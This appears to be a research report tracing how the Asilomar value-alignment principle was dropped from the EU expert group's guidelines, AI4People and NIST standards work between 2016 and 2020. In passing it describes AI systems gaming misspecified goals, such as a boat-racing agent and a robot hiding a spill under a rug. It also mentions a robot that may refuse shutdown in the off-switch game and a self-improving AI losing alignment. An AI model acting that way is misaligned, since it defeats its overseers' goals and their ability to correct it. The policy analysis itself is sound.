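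CalMatters' *AJR 6* (2023) describes a third California text, a proposed resolution that urged the US government to halt for at least six months the training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The resolution cited a different Asilomar principle, number 20, which says that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". That principle is about how much is at stake, so it fits an argument for a pause better than a design requirement would. The resolution never left the Assembly's privacy committee.

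### How the principle disappeared in Europe

The HLEG took its five ethical principles from AI4People, whose committee of 12 experts began work in February 2018. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six lists: the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration, the general principles of the engineering society IEEE, a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers, a code proposed by a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and charities. They counted 47 principles across the lists and said their five captured the meaning of all 47.

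If so, the meaning of principle 10 should be somewhere in the five principles. The paper explains each one by quoting or naming parts of the original lists, so readers can check where the Asilomar material went.

| AI4People principle | What the paper takes from Asilomar |
|---|---|
| Beneficence (do good) | The common good |
| Non-maleficence (do no harm) | Privacy, the AI arms race, self-improving AI, caution about future capabilities |
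| Autonomy (let people decide) | Human control, principle 16 |
| Justice (be fair) | Shared benefit and shared prosperity |
| Explicability | Transparency |

Principle 10 does not appear under any of the paper's headings. Autonomy comes closest, since the paper limits machines there as well as protecting people's choices. It says people should decide what to delegate and be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. This preserves part of corrigibility, but being able to override a system helps only if someone notices that it has the wrong goal.

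A wrong goal could also come under non-maleficence if it leads to harm. Floridi and colleagues noticed that the original lists did not make clear whether the developers or the technology should avoid doing harm, "whether it is Frankenstein or his monster". They decided that the principle did not have to settle this, because the point was to prevent harm, "whether from the intent of humans or the unpredicted behaviour of machines". That is sensible in a statement of ethics, since accidental harm is as bad for the victim as deliberate harm. But for policy drafting, it groups misuse with misalignment, and they need different remedies.

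Alignment does come up later, in one of the paper's 20 recommendations. It proposes that the public help decide which tasks to keep away from AI, "to ensure alignment with societal values". The recommendation is about which tasks a society delegates and doesn't address whether a system pursues the goal people had in mind when they delegated a task to it.

The merger therefore dropped the idea that a system's goals need checking, along with the demand that developers keep providing assurance while the system is in use. Many results of a bad goal would still violate the five principles. A system that injured someone would violate non-maleficence, and explicability would help investigators find out why the injury happened. But principle 10 would have applied before the injury, when the developer was choosing what to reward.

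Principle 10 was probably lost because the merger started from the headings of medical ethics. Medicine has no equivalent principle, because a drug does not pursue a goal. Floridi and colleagues did add a heading that medicine lacked, explicability, but they found some version of that idea in all the lists. They quote no clause on value alignment from any of the other five lists.

Hostility to the subject is a less likely explanation, because one of the paper's 13 authors, Francesca Rossi, had wanted to extend principle 10 at Asilomar. The paper does not record what each author argued for, so she may have tried to keep the principle and failed, or she may have thought autonomy covered it.

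The High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) published its draft about three weeks after the AI4People paper came out. A footnote in the draft lists the Asilomar principles first among the sources that AI4People had analyzed. The HLEG liked the five principles because they covered "most of the principles" that other groups had put forward. This claim is more modest than AI4People's own, since it allows that some may have been left out.

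The draft moved further from Asilomar. Under the principle of autonomy, the experts gave users the right to know when they are dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. They dropped the phrase "human-chosen objectives", which Floridi and colleagues had quoted. The draft mentions value alignment elsewhere, but its five principles use the word "aligned" only once, in a sentence about remedies for people whose preferences no longer match how others use their data.

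Still, an HLEG member who followed the footnote to the Asilomar list would have found principle 10 within a minute. The supply-side explanation therefore has to account for a short, public sentence that was already written as a principle. A defender of that explanation can still point out that FLI listed it as one of 23 principles and did not explain why a drafter should choose it.

### Endorsing a list and adopting a clause

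A legislator can vote for the 23 principles without deciding what the tenth, value alignment, means, and nobody has to change anything afterwards. One legislator might support the list because principle 12 covers privacy, and another because Google's head of AI signed it and they want California to stay ahead in AI. California's unanimous votes show that the word "alignment" did not stop legislators from supporting the list, but they are weak evidence that the same legislators would have accepted a duty based on it.

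To make principle 10 a requirement, the legislature would have had to define its terms, choose a test and a pass mark, and say who was responsible. It could have started with the state's own purchases, by requiring any company selling California a system that acts without a person approving each step to report the system's intended goal, the company's search for loopholes, and any failures after the sale. The report would not have provided the assurance the principle called for, which nobody knew how to provide, but an official could have checked whether the company had filed it.

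Such a clause would have met more resistance than ACR 215. Companies could have complained about the cost, and legislators could have asked for an example of a misaligned system harming a public agency. Someone would have had to answer them, attend the hearings and negotiate the wording. Adding a question to the HLEG's voluntary assessment list would have taken less work, but someone would still have had to propose it.

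FLI aimed for endorsements. After the California vote, Jessica Cussins, who led its AI policy work, said FLI encouraged other governments to support the 23 principles. Support for a list is easier to win, and it can give later advocates something to cite. But it leaves drafters without guidance on which principle to turn into a rule first. By the time the HLEG took comments on its draft, principle 10 needed someone to argue for it separately.

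## What AI-risk organizations told public consultations, 2017–2020

FLI co-wrote two submissions to NIST in 2019, neither of which mentioned principle 10, on value alignment. CSER, CHAI and OpenAI also wrote to NIST or the HLEG that year. CHAI explained alignment at length and OpenAI described it in half a sentence, but none of these organizations asked the drafters to add it to their list of properties.

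### Who replied

NIST posted every relevant comment it received by the deadline for its 2019 request. Its list, *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards*, has 97 entries, and two of them (2%) came from AI-risk organizations. UC Berkeley's Center for Human Compatible AI (CHAI) sent one. The other was a joint reply by the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019). Two CSER researchers, Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, contributed to the joint reply through another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

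OpenAI (2019) also replied, bringing the alignment community's share to 3%. Counting CSET would bring the community's total to four entries. The list includes Google, which had the same parent company as DeepMind, but not DeepMind itself or MIRI.

The joint group, CHAI and OpenAI all missed the original deadline of 31 May. They could still take part because NIST had extended the deadline to 10 June after other people asked for more time (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Standards*, 2019).

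Even a small group could write often. Ron Rudnicki of CUBRC, a research company, was named on four entries, twice as many as all the AI-risk organizations together. He wrote about ontologies, standard vocabularies that let computers share data. In its final plan, NIST listed ontologies among its "knowledge" standards and gave one as an example of a standard in progress. NIST might have done so without his letters, but the vocabularies he was writing about already existed.

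NIST published its draft plan on 2 July and took comments until 19 July. In the post *NIST draft plan for AI standards development*, a LessWrong user urged readers to send comments on safety then and in every later consultation. But the user did not know what kind of comment would have the most influence, or what view of safety would suit a standards body. Of the 43 entries in NIST's *Public Comments* (2019), one came from AI-risk organizations, and it was from the same joint group. CHAI and OpenAI did not comment on the draft.

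Avin and Belfield submitted comments to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI on behalf of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Alignment researchers may also have written some of the several hundred other comments.

| Date (2019) | Body | Authors | Explained alignment? | Asked for it as a property? | Asked for instead | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1 February | HLEG | Avin and Belfield | No | No | 15 methods, mostly against misuse; separate requirements for robustness and safety | HLEG merged robustness and safety |
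| 6 June | NIST | Joint group | In passing, as research on specification | No | Five standards; a national testbed; use of standards in government contracts | None clear |
| 7 June | NIST | CHAI | Yes, at length | No | Side-effect reviews; long-term studies of users; publication norms | None clear |
| 10 June | NIST | OpenAI | Briefly, as part of AI safety | No | Forecasting standards; workshops; a safety testbed | None clear |
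| 19 July | NIST, on its draft | Joint group | No | No | Ten edits | Two adopted in full, three in part |

The table covers only the HLEG and NIST. Four other consultations invited comments: the House of Lords inquiry into AI (2017), the update of the US research plan (2018), the White House's draft guidance on regulating AI (2020) and the EU White Paper (2020). Their files were not searched for this comparison, so the table is not evidence that AI-risk organizations ignored these consultations or left alignment out of their replies.

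### CSER's advice to the EU experts

The HLEG had invited suggestions for further methods of meeting its requirements, and Avin and Belfield offered 15. Eight were technical, such as security features in AI chips, and seven were non-technical, such as protection for whistleblowers. Most came from the report on malicious use that both had helped write.

They wrote that in certain circumstances it might be appropriate to monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI, as governments already monitor fissile material. Asking developers how they check that a system has the right goal would have been a much smaller request, so general caution about policy is a poor explanation for why their letter left it out.

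The method closest to alignment was formal verification, which Avin and Belfield described as a mathematical proof that a system "will operate as intended". Engineers had verified a compiler, which translates programs into machine code, and the core of an operating system. But such a proof shows only that software meets its written specification. A cleaning robot proven to maximize its reward could still hide a spill under a rug if the reward itself was wrong.

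They also advised the HLEG on how to talk about AI. They thought the "robot apocalypse" and the dream of effortless automation both had obvious shortcomings as themes, and suggested that "dual-use" might be more productive. A dual-use technology can help or harm depending on who has it. The term describes misuse well, but it draws attention to the user's intentions and away from the system's goal.

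Avin and Belfield commented on only one part of the list of requirements, the draft's separate items for robustness and safety. They argued that the two "work best as stand-alone requirements" because researchers study them in distinct fields. They compared an AI system to a bridge, which nobody would call trustworthy unless it could withstand attack and was safe for the people crossing it.

The HLEG did not take this advice, and its final guidelines have a single requirement called "technical robustness and safety". The experts probably combined the two to tidy up the list, since they merged eight of the draft's ten requirements into pairs, including privacy and data governance.

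Alignment lost little in the merger, because CSER had not asked for the safety requirement to cover it. The HLEG's draft had defined safety partly as ensuring that a system does "what it is supposed to do". Avin and Belfield described safety only as not harming users, resources or the environment, leaving out the part that an alignment researcher would have wanted to strengthen. The experts were still willing to add requirements at this stage, since the final seven include societal and environmental well-being, which was not among the draft's ten.

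### The joint reply's five standards

Two months before the joint reply, its main author, Cihon (2019), explained in *Standards for AI Governance* why he thought standards mattered. He argued that market pressure leads companies to develop standards for products but does little to produce standards for how researchers conduct experiments, because experiments aren't sold to customers. He also observed that leading AI research organizations worried about the risks were "conspicuously absent" from standards committees. OpenAI's charter, for example, treated sharing research on standards as something for the future.

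The joint group made the same argument to NIST. It said that customers, reputation and the fear of lawsuits push companies towards standards for what they sell, so officials who look only at market demand will underestimate the need for AI safety standards. The group named specification, oversight and robustness as AI safety problems, but did not explain that specification means giving a system the right goal.

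In response to NIST's question about the "trustworthy aspects" of AI, the joint group recommended two existing lists as starting points: the OECD principles, which the United States had signed fifteen days earlier, and the assessment list in the HLEG's guidelines. Quoting principles that the government had just accepted was a sensible way to persuade a government agency. But neither list included alignment, and the group's members from the alignment community did not propose adding it, although NIST's question was a natural place to do so.

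The group then proposed five standards:

- certificates showing that developers have trained a system to cope with unusual or hostile inputs;
- a scale of explainability, which would record who can understand an explanation and whether it describes what the system really did;
- shared vocabularies for explanations in fields such as finance and health care;
- a process standard for developing AI safely;
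- declarations in a format that computers can read, for example from a mapping service whose sponsors influence the routes it recommends.

The safety process standard came closest to alignment. In one version, researchers would fill out a checklist before deploying a system, recording a precise specification, the measures they had taken to make the system robust, and their methods of assurance. DeepMind's researchers had divided AI safety into these same three parts in 2018.

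For a cleaning robot, the developer might write that the floor must also be clean under the rugs, that the robot has worked in ten different homes, and that a technician will lift the rugs once a week. An inspector who didn't know how to measure alignment could still confirm that the developer had filled in the checklist. The proposal therefore had a responsible party and a simple check, but it did not set a pass mark.

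The group also suggested that developers declare which kinds of side effects they had considered, such as a robot knocking over a vase on its way to clean up a spill, and how they had designed the system's incentives to prevent them. The group could cite recent work by DeepMind researchers on measuring such effects.

An official might easily have missed the process standard. The group's summary at the start of the section listed "explainability with domain-specific language" twice and left the process standard out. This must have been a slip, but it kept the idea closest to alignment out of the part a busy reader was most likely to see.

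The group's general advice also worked against this proposal. It supported the US policy of preferring performance standards, which say what a product must achieve, to prescriptive ones, which say how to build it. A performance standard suits car exhaust because an inspector can measure the gas. Nobody could measure whether a robot had the right goal, so a rule about the development process, like the one the group had proposed, was more realistic.

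Much of the rest of the reply covered how the government should take part in standards work. The group asked for a national AI testbed at NIST, more engagement with international committees, help for small companies, and a signal that standards would later become conditions in government contracts. It told NIST that the government itself particularly needed standards on accountability and bias. The word "alignment" appears once, in a sentence about US alignment with the work of international standards bodies.

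### How CHAI and OpenAI explained the problem

NIST first asked what AI standards already existed. CHAI answered that the whole field had a "standard model", in which people give a machine an objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can. CHAI called this a mistake, because people cannot specify their objectives fully and correctly, and may not know what they prefer until they have experienced it. This directly challenged an assumption behind the HLEG's and the OECD's lists, since both had defined AI as pursuing goals that people supply.

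CHAI used the example of social media companies, which had built algorithms to maximize clicks. It wrote that these algorithms had caused "very serious harms to society", but cited no study of those harms. Officials would have found social media more relevant than a boat in a video game. The example also raises the question of whose goals count, because a company that wants clicks and gets them has a system aligned with its designers' intentions, even if users regret the time they spent on it.

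CHAI then presented assistance games, in which the machine is unsure what the person wants. CHAI said such a machine defers to the human "in a mathematically provable sense" and will allow people to shut it off. This claim was too strong, because in the off-switch game a robot that trusts its own judgment more than the person's does not defer. CHAI did say it was still extending the theory to cover several people and human error, and it did not ask NIST to require the approach.

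CHAI's most practical idea for alignment was a new kind of audit. The audit would identify everything a system can affect, define what counts as benefit and harm, and then examine whether the system is in fact beneficial. An audit of a video recommendation app, for example, might check its effects on users' sleep and opinions as well as on their entertainment. A system could meet its developer's objective and still fail, so the audit would test whether the system was aligned with its users. CHAI did not say who would define benefit.

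Later in its reply, CHAI asked for three new standards:

- **Published side-effect reviews.** Anyone deploying an AI system in the United States would publish an account of its possible negative effects, as builders do in environmental impact reports. Researchers would do the same in grant proposals. The National Science Foundation already required them to describe the benefits of their work, but not the risks.
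- **User cohort audits.** A company with enough American users would pay an outside auditor to study how its software affected them. CHAI suggested periods of one month, one year, three years and ten years, and questions about addiction, memory, attention and relationships.
- **Publication norms.** Researchers would have a process for deciding whether a result is too dangerous to release. CHAI pointed to OpenAI, which had recently withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

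The user cohort audits could have produced better evidence about alignment than any test available at the time. If many people regret using an app but cannot stop, the app is probably not serving their goals, and an auditor can learn about that regret by asking them. CHAI offered the details only as an illustration and did not say how many users an audit needed or what level of regret was too high. Most versions of the software would also be replaced before a ten-year study ended.

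CHAI did not connect any of this to NIST's question about trustworthy properties. In its answer, it recommended that people other than a system's developers assess the system. It also suggested that the government endorse the principles of AI safety, transparency and accountability, which were familiar from other lists of AI principles.

OpenAI first asked for forecasting standards. It wanted NIST to define a well-formed prediction as one with a clear outcome, a probability and a date, so that officials could tell which experts had a good record. It then turned to AI safety, and wrote that part of this work was to make sure that AI systems still act on the human values "imparted to them by their developers or operators" as they become more powerful. This goal is very close to alignment as defined in this report.

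OpenAI also said that researchers and companies did not agree enough on what a safety standard for an AI system would be. It described virtual worlds full of hazards that its researchers were building to test whether a program could explore safely. It thought the field might eventually agree on a set of these worlds. In the meantime, it asked NIST to hold workshops and build an "AI Safety Testbed" with a computing cluster, a few robots and a collection of tests open to everyone.

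OpenAI's requests were reasonable for an organization that wanted better tests before rules, but they gave NIST no reason to list alignment in 2019. NIST was listing other properties that it could not yet measure, so OpenAI could have asked for better tests and for alignment to be listed.

The Partnership on AI, whose members included companies, academics and civil society groups, instead wrote in its reply about the risk scores that courts used, and attached ten minimum requirements for them. No existing tool met all ten. Two of the requirements resemble alignment. One is that training data must measure the variables the designers intended. A tool trained on arrest records to predict crime, for example, may instead learn to predict where the police are active. The other is that policymakers must make sure the tools reflect public policy goals.

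The Partnership called its list a roadmap for standards rather than a set of standards. But the list showed that a drafter could ask whether a product was pursuing the right goal without first accepting a theory about advanced AI. None of the alignment groups gave NIST a comparable list for a single product.

### What NIST changed

NIST was still deciding what belonged on its list of trustworthy characteristics when it published the draft in July, so it was a good time for respondents to propose additions. The draft named accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety and privacy, but NIST added that there was "still much discussion" about which characteristics to include. Within five weeks, it had removed robustness and privacy and added resiliency, objectivity and accountability.

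NIST also gave respondents a form with a column for the exact wording they wanted. The joint group filled in ten rows, and comparing them with the final plan shows how NIST handled each proposed edit.

| The group's edit | NIST's final plan |
|---|---|
| Add an appendix naming the standards behind each category in the tables | No new appendix |
| Delete a sentence leaving system owners to decide which risks to accept | Kept, but "within existing regulations and policies" |
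| Say that work on ethical standards is under way | Not added |
| Stop tying the role of ethics in standards to the degree of risk | Kept, with more detail about risk |
| Say that standards should support robust, secure and safe systems throughout their life cycles | Adopted word for word |
| Add fairness and accountability to the list of characteristics | Accountability added, fairness not |
| Add security to the purposes of testing | Adopted |
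| Have auditing tools record the broader consequences of using a system | Different wording, on gaps between predicted and actual outcomes |
| Call for buying "safe and trustworthy" products | Not added |
| Be "principled" as well as flexible when choosing standards | Not added |

The sentence about life cycles is the clearest sign of influence. NIST's draft named two areas where there was some consensus about ethics and standards. The final plan added a third, the group's sentence that AI systems should "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". Another respondent may have sent the same sentence, and the group noted that several earlier replies had used similar language. The sentence also came almost directly from the OECD principles, so NIST was accepting something the US government had already signed.

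This is good evidence that NIST would use a short, finished sentence when it received one. It is weaker evidence about how NIST would have treated a new idea. The agency turned down fairness, which researchers could measure better than most properties on its list, although it may have meant "objectivity" to partly cover fairness. NIST also wasn't waiting for finished standards, since its final plan included trustworthiness, the only one of the plan's nine areas of AI standards for which it marked nothing as available.

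CHAI's argument about objectives seems to have had no effect on NIST, which treated the central problem of value alignment as a routine step in product development. In a footnote added after the draft, NIST advised organizations to "articulate the values that should be encompassed in their product or service" and said they could then develop AI systems that incorporate those values. CHAI had told NIST two months earlier that people cannot fully write down what they want, and nobody had shown how to build values into a machine reliably.

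One other change loosely resembles the side-effect review CHAI had asked for. In the draft, NIST said that documented examples of AI use should include information about how people were using the system. In the final version, it added that they should also cover the practical implications for anyone the system might affect. But NIST already had CHAI's reply when it wrote the draft, so the addition more likely came from a comment on the draft.

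### Whether anyone offered a usable sentence

OpenAI's reply contained the sentence on alignment that would have been most useful to a drafter. With a little editing, it becomes the principle that AI systems should operate according to the values their developers or operators have given them. But OpenAI wrote the sentence to describe its own research, in one of 97 entries, and immediately went on to discuss the lack of agreed standards. An official would have had to notice that this description could be turned into a principle and then argue for it without OpenAI's help.

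The joint group's safety checklist needed even less work, because it had been proposed as a standard. NIST could have included a line encouraging developers to record what a system is meant to do and how they checked that it does so. That would have covered much of what alignment researchers wanted from an ordinary product. When the group was choosing exact wording for the plan in July, it did not raise the idea again and asked for fairness and accountability instead.

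CSER sent the HLEG nothing comparable. Avin and Belfield praised the assessment list as useful to researchers and company employees, and they could have asked for one more question on it.

The replies fit the supply-side explanation well. There were few of them, they dealt mostly with research, methods and procedures, and the one that explained alignment best contained no request for it. But they do not show that the drafters would have agreed to such a request. NIST rejected half of the joint group's edits outright, including two that would have added at most three words about safety, trust or principle, and the HLEG ignored a plain request about its headings. Nobody raised alignment as a property with either body in these replies, so neither had to accept or refuse it.

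FLI was in the best position to raise the question because it already had principle 10 and helped fill in NIST's form. Its staff may have thought the principle too demanding for a standards agency, since the principle says that designers can assure alignment throughout a system's operation, and OpenAI had just told NIST that the field had no agreed way to assure safety. A more modest version would have fitted easily into the draft plan. NIST wrote in the draft that standards should ensure that "human interactions and values are considered" during development and testing, and in the final plan it added abilities, disabilities and diversity as examples. FLI could have proposed another example, whether the system pursues the goals its users intend.

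## The passage on long-term risk that the EU expert group drafted and removed

In December 2018 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) warned in a footnote to its draft that a self-improving AI might "lose alignment with human values". The passage came from the group's own members, and the group had to decide what to do with it. By April 2019 it had cut the warning. Drafters never had to accept or reject alignment in response to the replies sent to NIST and the Commission.

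This is the clearest case of drafters removing alignment language from a draft. However, the footnote belonged to a passage about conscious machines and the distant future, and it contained no requirements for companies. Its removal is therefore weaker evidence of how the same people would have treated an ordinary requirement on alignment.

### The members and their rules

The Commission chose 52 experts from 28 countries, including Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at the University of Mainz. In *AI at the service of society*, his slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers.

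Klöver and Fanta reported that some companies were represented in the group in more than one way. The software company SAP had its own AI expert in the group and links to the lobby association Digitaleurope, which also had a seat. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Jaan Tallinn, the expert group's only member from the alignment community, was one of the main private funders of work on AI risk, so he knew the subject and could have paid for help with drafting.

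The group's rules made it hard to keep anything that a few members strongly opposed. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members had to adopt their documents by consensus and could vote only if they failed to reach it. Anyone who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. FLI's Asilomar principles, by comparison, needed the support of 90% of participants. In a group of 52, a principle could have met that standard with five people against it, but five determined opponents are enough to prevent a consensus.

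The group also had only six months to write the draft and three more to revise it, while preparing a second report on policy and investment. Smuha wrote that members criticized the schedule.

### What the draft said

The first chapter of the draft ended with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, scoring citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The last of these, section 5.5, opened with a note that the subject had proved "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on how far it raised concerns. The HLEG asked for the public's views on it at both the start and end of the section.

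The passage argued that present AI handles only narrow tasks and the most worrying future systems may be very unlikely, but some of them could do very great harm. It concluded that people should keep such systems in mind and fund research to reduce the uncertainty. This is a standard way to reason about rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people is as bad, on average, as the certain death of a thousand.

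But the HLEG also called these events "black swans", which it defined as events so rare that science cannot calculate their probability. The multiplication requires a probability, so a funder could not have used the passage to decide how much the research was worth.

The HLEG gave three examples of long-term risks, each with a footnote. Only one was mainly about alignment.

| Example | Concern in the footnote | Connection to alignment |
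|---|---|---|
| Artificial consciousness | Machines might suffer, and some might need rights | None, since a perfectly aligned machine could still suffer |
| Artificial moral agents | Machines that act on their own moral judgments could weaken human responsibility | Partial, since such a machine might overrule its user |
| Self-improving AGI | A system that builds its own successors might lose alignment with human values | Direct |

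Consciousness probably came first because of Metzinger. In *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018), he had already called for a moratorium on creating it, arguing that conscious machines could suffer but would have no legal status and no ethics committee to represent their interests. This is a serious moral question, but it is separate from whether a machine does what people intend. The alignment footnote had therefore entered the draft alongside a different cause that many readers would find much stranger.

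### Why footnote 20 asked for so little

The warning about alignment, in footnote 20, concerned an AGI that could develop a more powerful AGI without supervision. The HLEG wrote that such a system might stop sharing human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nobody could be sure that the process would preserve its goals. "Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, had addressed a similar problem with successor systems.

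The footnote was based on the assumption that designers could initially put the right values into a machine. Much of the alignment research at the time was about why they couldn't. For example, OpenAI's boat-racing agent pursued the wrong goal without building a successor.

The main text relied on a similar assumption when it described current AI as needing trained scientists and engineers "to precisely specify its targets". OpenAI's researchers were well trained and specified their target precisely, but it was the wrong target.

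The HLEG also said that the concern did not yet apply to current systems, or to ones that gradually improve by learning from experience. That exempted every product a regulator could have inspected, including a cleaning robot that learns its way around an owner's home. A company that read the footnote would have concluded that alignment was a problem only for systems that others might build in the future.

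Under other critical concerns, the HLEG told developers to make sure that people could tell when they were dealing with a machine, and to let people opt out of some kinds of scoring. In Section 5.5, it asked for research funding but placed no duty on companies selling products. In footnote 20, it added that researchers working on self-improving AGI should follow safety conditions and "the ethics of risk". Its summary of the chapter reduced all five concerns to the advice to "remain vigilant".

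The draft also did not include alignment among the ten requirements in its next chapter. The members who removed footnote 20 were deleting an explanation of one long-term risk rather than a proposed property of trustworthy AI.

### From the draft to the final text

Respondents to the public consultation were as divided as the HLEG's members. Smuha described AGI and artificial moral agents as the subject of the most blatantly contradictory comments. Some wanted the HLEG to include these concerns and others wanted it to leave them out, so the comments could not settle the argument.

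Not everyone who took the passage seriously read it as a warning about alignment. The Conference of European Churches wrote in its *Comments on draft ethics guidelines on AI* (2019) that the long-term questions went beyond law and injustice and concerned human nature. It singled out artificial consciousness and moral decision-making, and concluded that religions had to be part of the discussion. This was a reasonable response to two of the passage's three examples, but it would not have helped anyone write a rule about a system's goals.

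According to the timeline in Metzinger's slides, the members hoped to agree in principle on the first two chapters on 14 February 2019, but they did not reach agreement on AGI. Smuha wrote that AGI caused more discussion than any other point, and that the group debated it until the last hour of its last meeting, on 19 March. The guidelines were due at the Commission the next day.

The final guidelines keep a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, which recommends assessing them regularly but does not describe any. Klöver and Fanta therefore slightly overstated the change when they reported that the section had disappeared completely, apart from a footnote. The group moved the examples to that footnote, which says that some members considered AGI, artificial consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence long-term risks, while many others thought this unrealistic. The group dropped the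 explanation of how a system could lose alignment with human values.

A reader of the final text could therefore learn that experts disagreed about AGI, but not what the worried ones thought might go wrong.

### Who wanted it out

Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members. They reported that Virginia Dignum, who works on AI ethics at Umeå University, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. They did not say who told them this, and they printed no response from Dignum or Floridi. The claim is specific enough to take seriously, but it rests on one article. Metzinger, the article's main named source on the passage, had also helped write the text that Dignum and Floridi reportedly opposed.

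Smuha did not mention a threat, but she wrote that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points, including AGI. This is consistent with the press report, in which two academics led the opposition. It also distinguishes AGI from the "red lines" that Metzinger had helped to draft, where he blamed members from industry.

The rules allowed Dignum and Floridi to dissent in writing instead of leaving. But if they did threaten to leave, the threat would have worked because critics were already complaining that the group had too few ethicists, and two prominent departures in the final weeks would have been embarrassing. The other members could have avoided that by giving up a passage that many of them thought unrealistic anyway.

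Floridi's opposition would not have been surprising. He had argued in a 2016 *Aeon* essay that truly intelligent machines are logically possible but so implausible that worrying about them distracts from real problems. Dignum's reasons are less clear. When the draft came out, she said in Umeå University's *Expert Group presents draft ethics guidelines on AI* that awareness of ethical consequences was a fundamental condition for trustworthy AI. Someone with that view might want guidelines to concentrate on systems that already affect people, but might equally want them to cover future ones.

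Dignum and Floridi had also both signed the AI4People paper, which briefly cited Asilomar's warnings about self-improving AI. They did not necessarily agree with those warnings, but they had accepted a mention of the subject, so they may have objected more to this version of it, with its suffering machines, than to any mention at all.

When the guidelines appeared, Metzinger said in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that they were a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. According to the excerpts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also called them "short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said that they ignored long-term risks. He did not attribute the passage's removal to a lack of good definitions. His slides listed AGI as one of several "unsolved issues", along with explicability, the HLEG's word for openness to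 explanation and scrutiny. He thought the guidelines had used rhetoric to cover up the difficulty of explicability.

A member who cared about both explicability and AGI judged both to be unsolved, but the group kept explicability as a principle and reduced AGI to a disputed example in a footnote. This fits poorly with the supply-side explanation, since the members' view of the subject seems to have mattered more than how well anyone could define it.

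### Tallinn and Häggström

The published accounts of the dispute do not describe Tallinn's role. He may have defended the passage to the end, or decided that AGI was not worth fighting over. He signed the final text, but so did every other member, including Metzinger, and nobody filed a dissent. When CSER announced the guidelines on 8 April, it named Tallinn as one of the experts, listed the seven requirements, and noted that many people in AI ethics had welcomed them. It did not mention that the group had cut a warning about long-term risk from AI, which CSER was founded partly to study.

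One outsider, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, is known to have helped with wording. He writes about risks from advanced AI and had commented publicly on the draft in January. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he wrote that he and Metzinger had "collaborated a bit" on text for the guidelines towards the end of the group's work, but that none of it reached the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his complaint that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed".

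Häggström's attempt shows that some text was offered. It does not show that drafters turned down a usable rule on alignment, because he did not say what the text proposed or which part of the guidelines it was for. It probably concerned long-term risk, given his interests and Metzinger's. He also made the attempt in the last weeks, when the members were trying to finish a document that 52 people could sign. That was a bad time to offer new paragraphs on their most divisive subject.

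### Whether a narrower proposal would have survived

Nobody seems to have proposed that the group leave out AGI and add one item to the assessment list under which developers would state the intended goal, search for loopholes in it, and repeat the search whenever the system changed. Repeating the search would have applied footnote 20's concern about changing systems to products already on sale. If Tallinn had suggested this in January 2019, we can only guess what would have happened to the proposal.

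A question about a cleaning robot would probably have done better than section 5.5. Smuha wrote that members widely accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks in general. They disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks, but they could have supported the question without settling this, even if they thought AGI unrealistic.

The same draft also included ideas close to alignment and corrigibility, with no warning of disagreement about them. In its advice on testing, the HLEG told developers to make sure that "the system behaves as intended throughout its entire life cycle and especially after deployment". In its advice on design, it said that AI should have a mechanism for "fail-safe shutdown". The group could write both sentences without mentioning a superintelligent machine. Neither goes as far as the research did, but adding a question about loopholes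 would have been a small step from what the HLEG had already written.

The red lines were narrow too, and the HLEG still dropped them, which points the other way. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a question on a voluntary checklist threatens a company much less than a ban on one of its products. Another reason for doubt is that the HLEG merged robustness and safety after CSER had asked in its reply to keep them apart.

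The group seems more likely to have folded alignment into its existing definition of safety than to have rejected it outright. A member could have pointed out that the draft already defined safety as the system doing "what it is supposed to do" and asked why alignment needed a separate item. Tallinn, or someone with his help, would have needed a quick answer. The boat example would have been a fair one, because the boat was doing exactly what it was supposed to do by the only measure its designers had given it.

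## Official and standards texts that did mention alignment

In October 2016 US officials published a national research plan for AI with a passage on alignment much like the one that the EU experts later cut. A new administration kept the passage in 2019. US officials may have welcomed alignment as a research topic but not as a requirement, though there is little evidence for either part of this explanation. The 2019 plan names no federal program on alignment. Officials also had almost no occasion to reject a requirement, because alignment researchers had asked the White House for research, and MIRI had advised it against broad regulation.

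### What the 2016 plan asked for

Two years before the HLEG published its draft, the National Science and Technology Council listed "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among five areas in which AI safety and security needed more investment. The other four were making systems explainable, earning users' trust, checking that systems work properly, and protecting them from attack.

The subsection on alignment opens with the prospect of software that rewrites itself. To keep such systems safe, the drafters called for research on:

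- self-monitoring, to check that a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals;
- confinement, to keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it;
- value learning;
- sets of values that provably withstand a system's changes to itself.

The alignment subsection is roughly 90 words, about as long as the one on explainability. It is about systems that may "eventually" exist, whereas the explainability subsection is about doctors who need to justify a diagnosis today. Because the alignment subsection covers only systems that rewrite their own software, it doesn't cover a cleaning robot that hides a spill under a rug.

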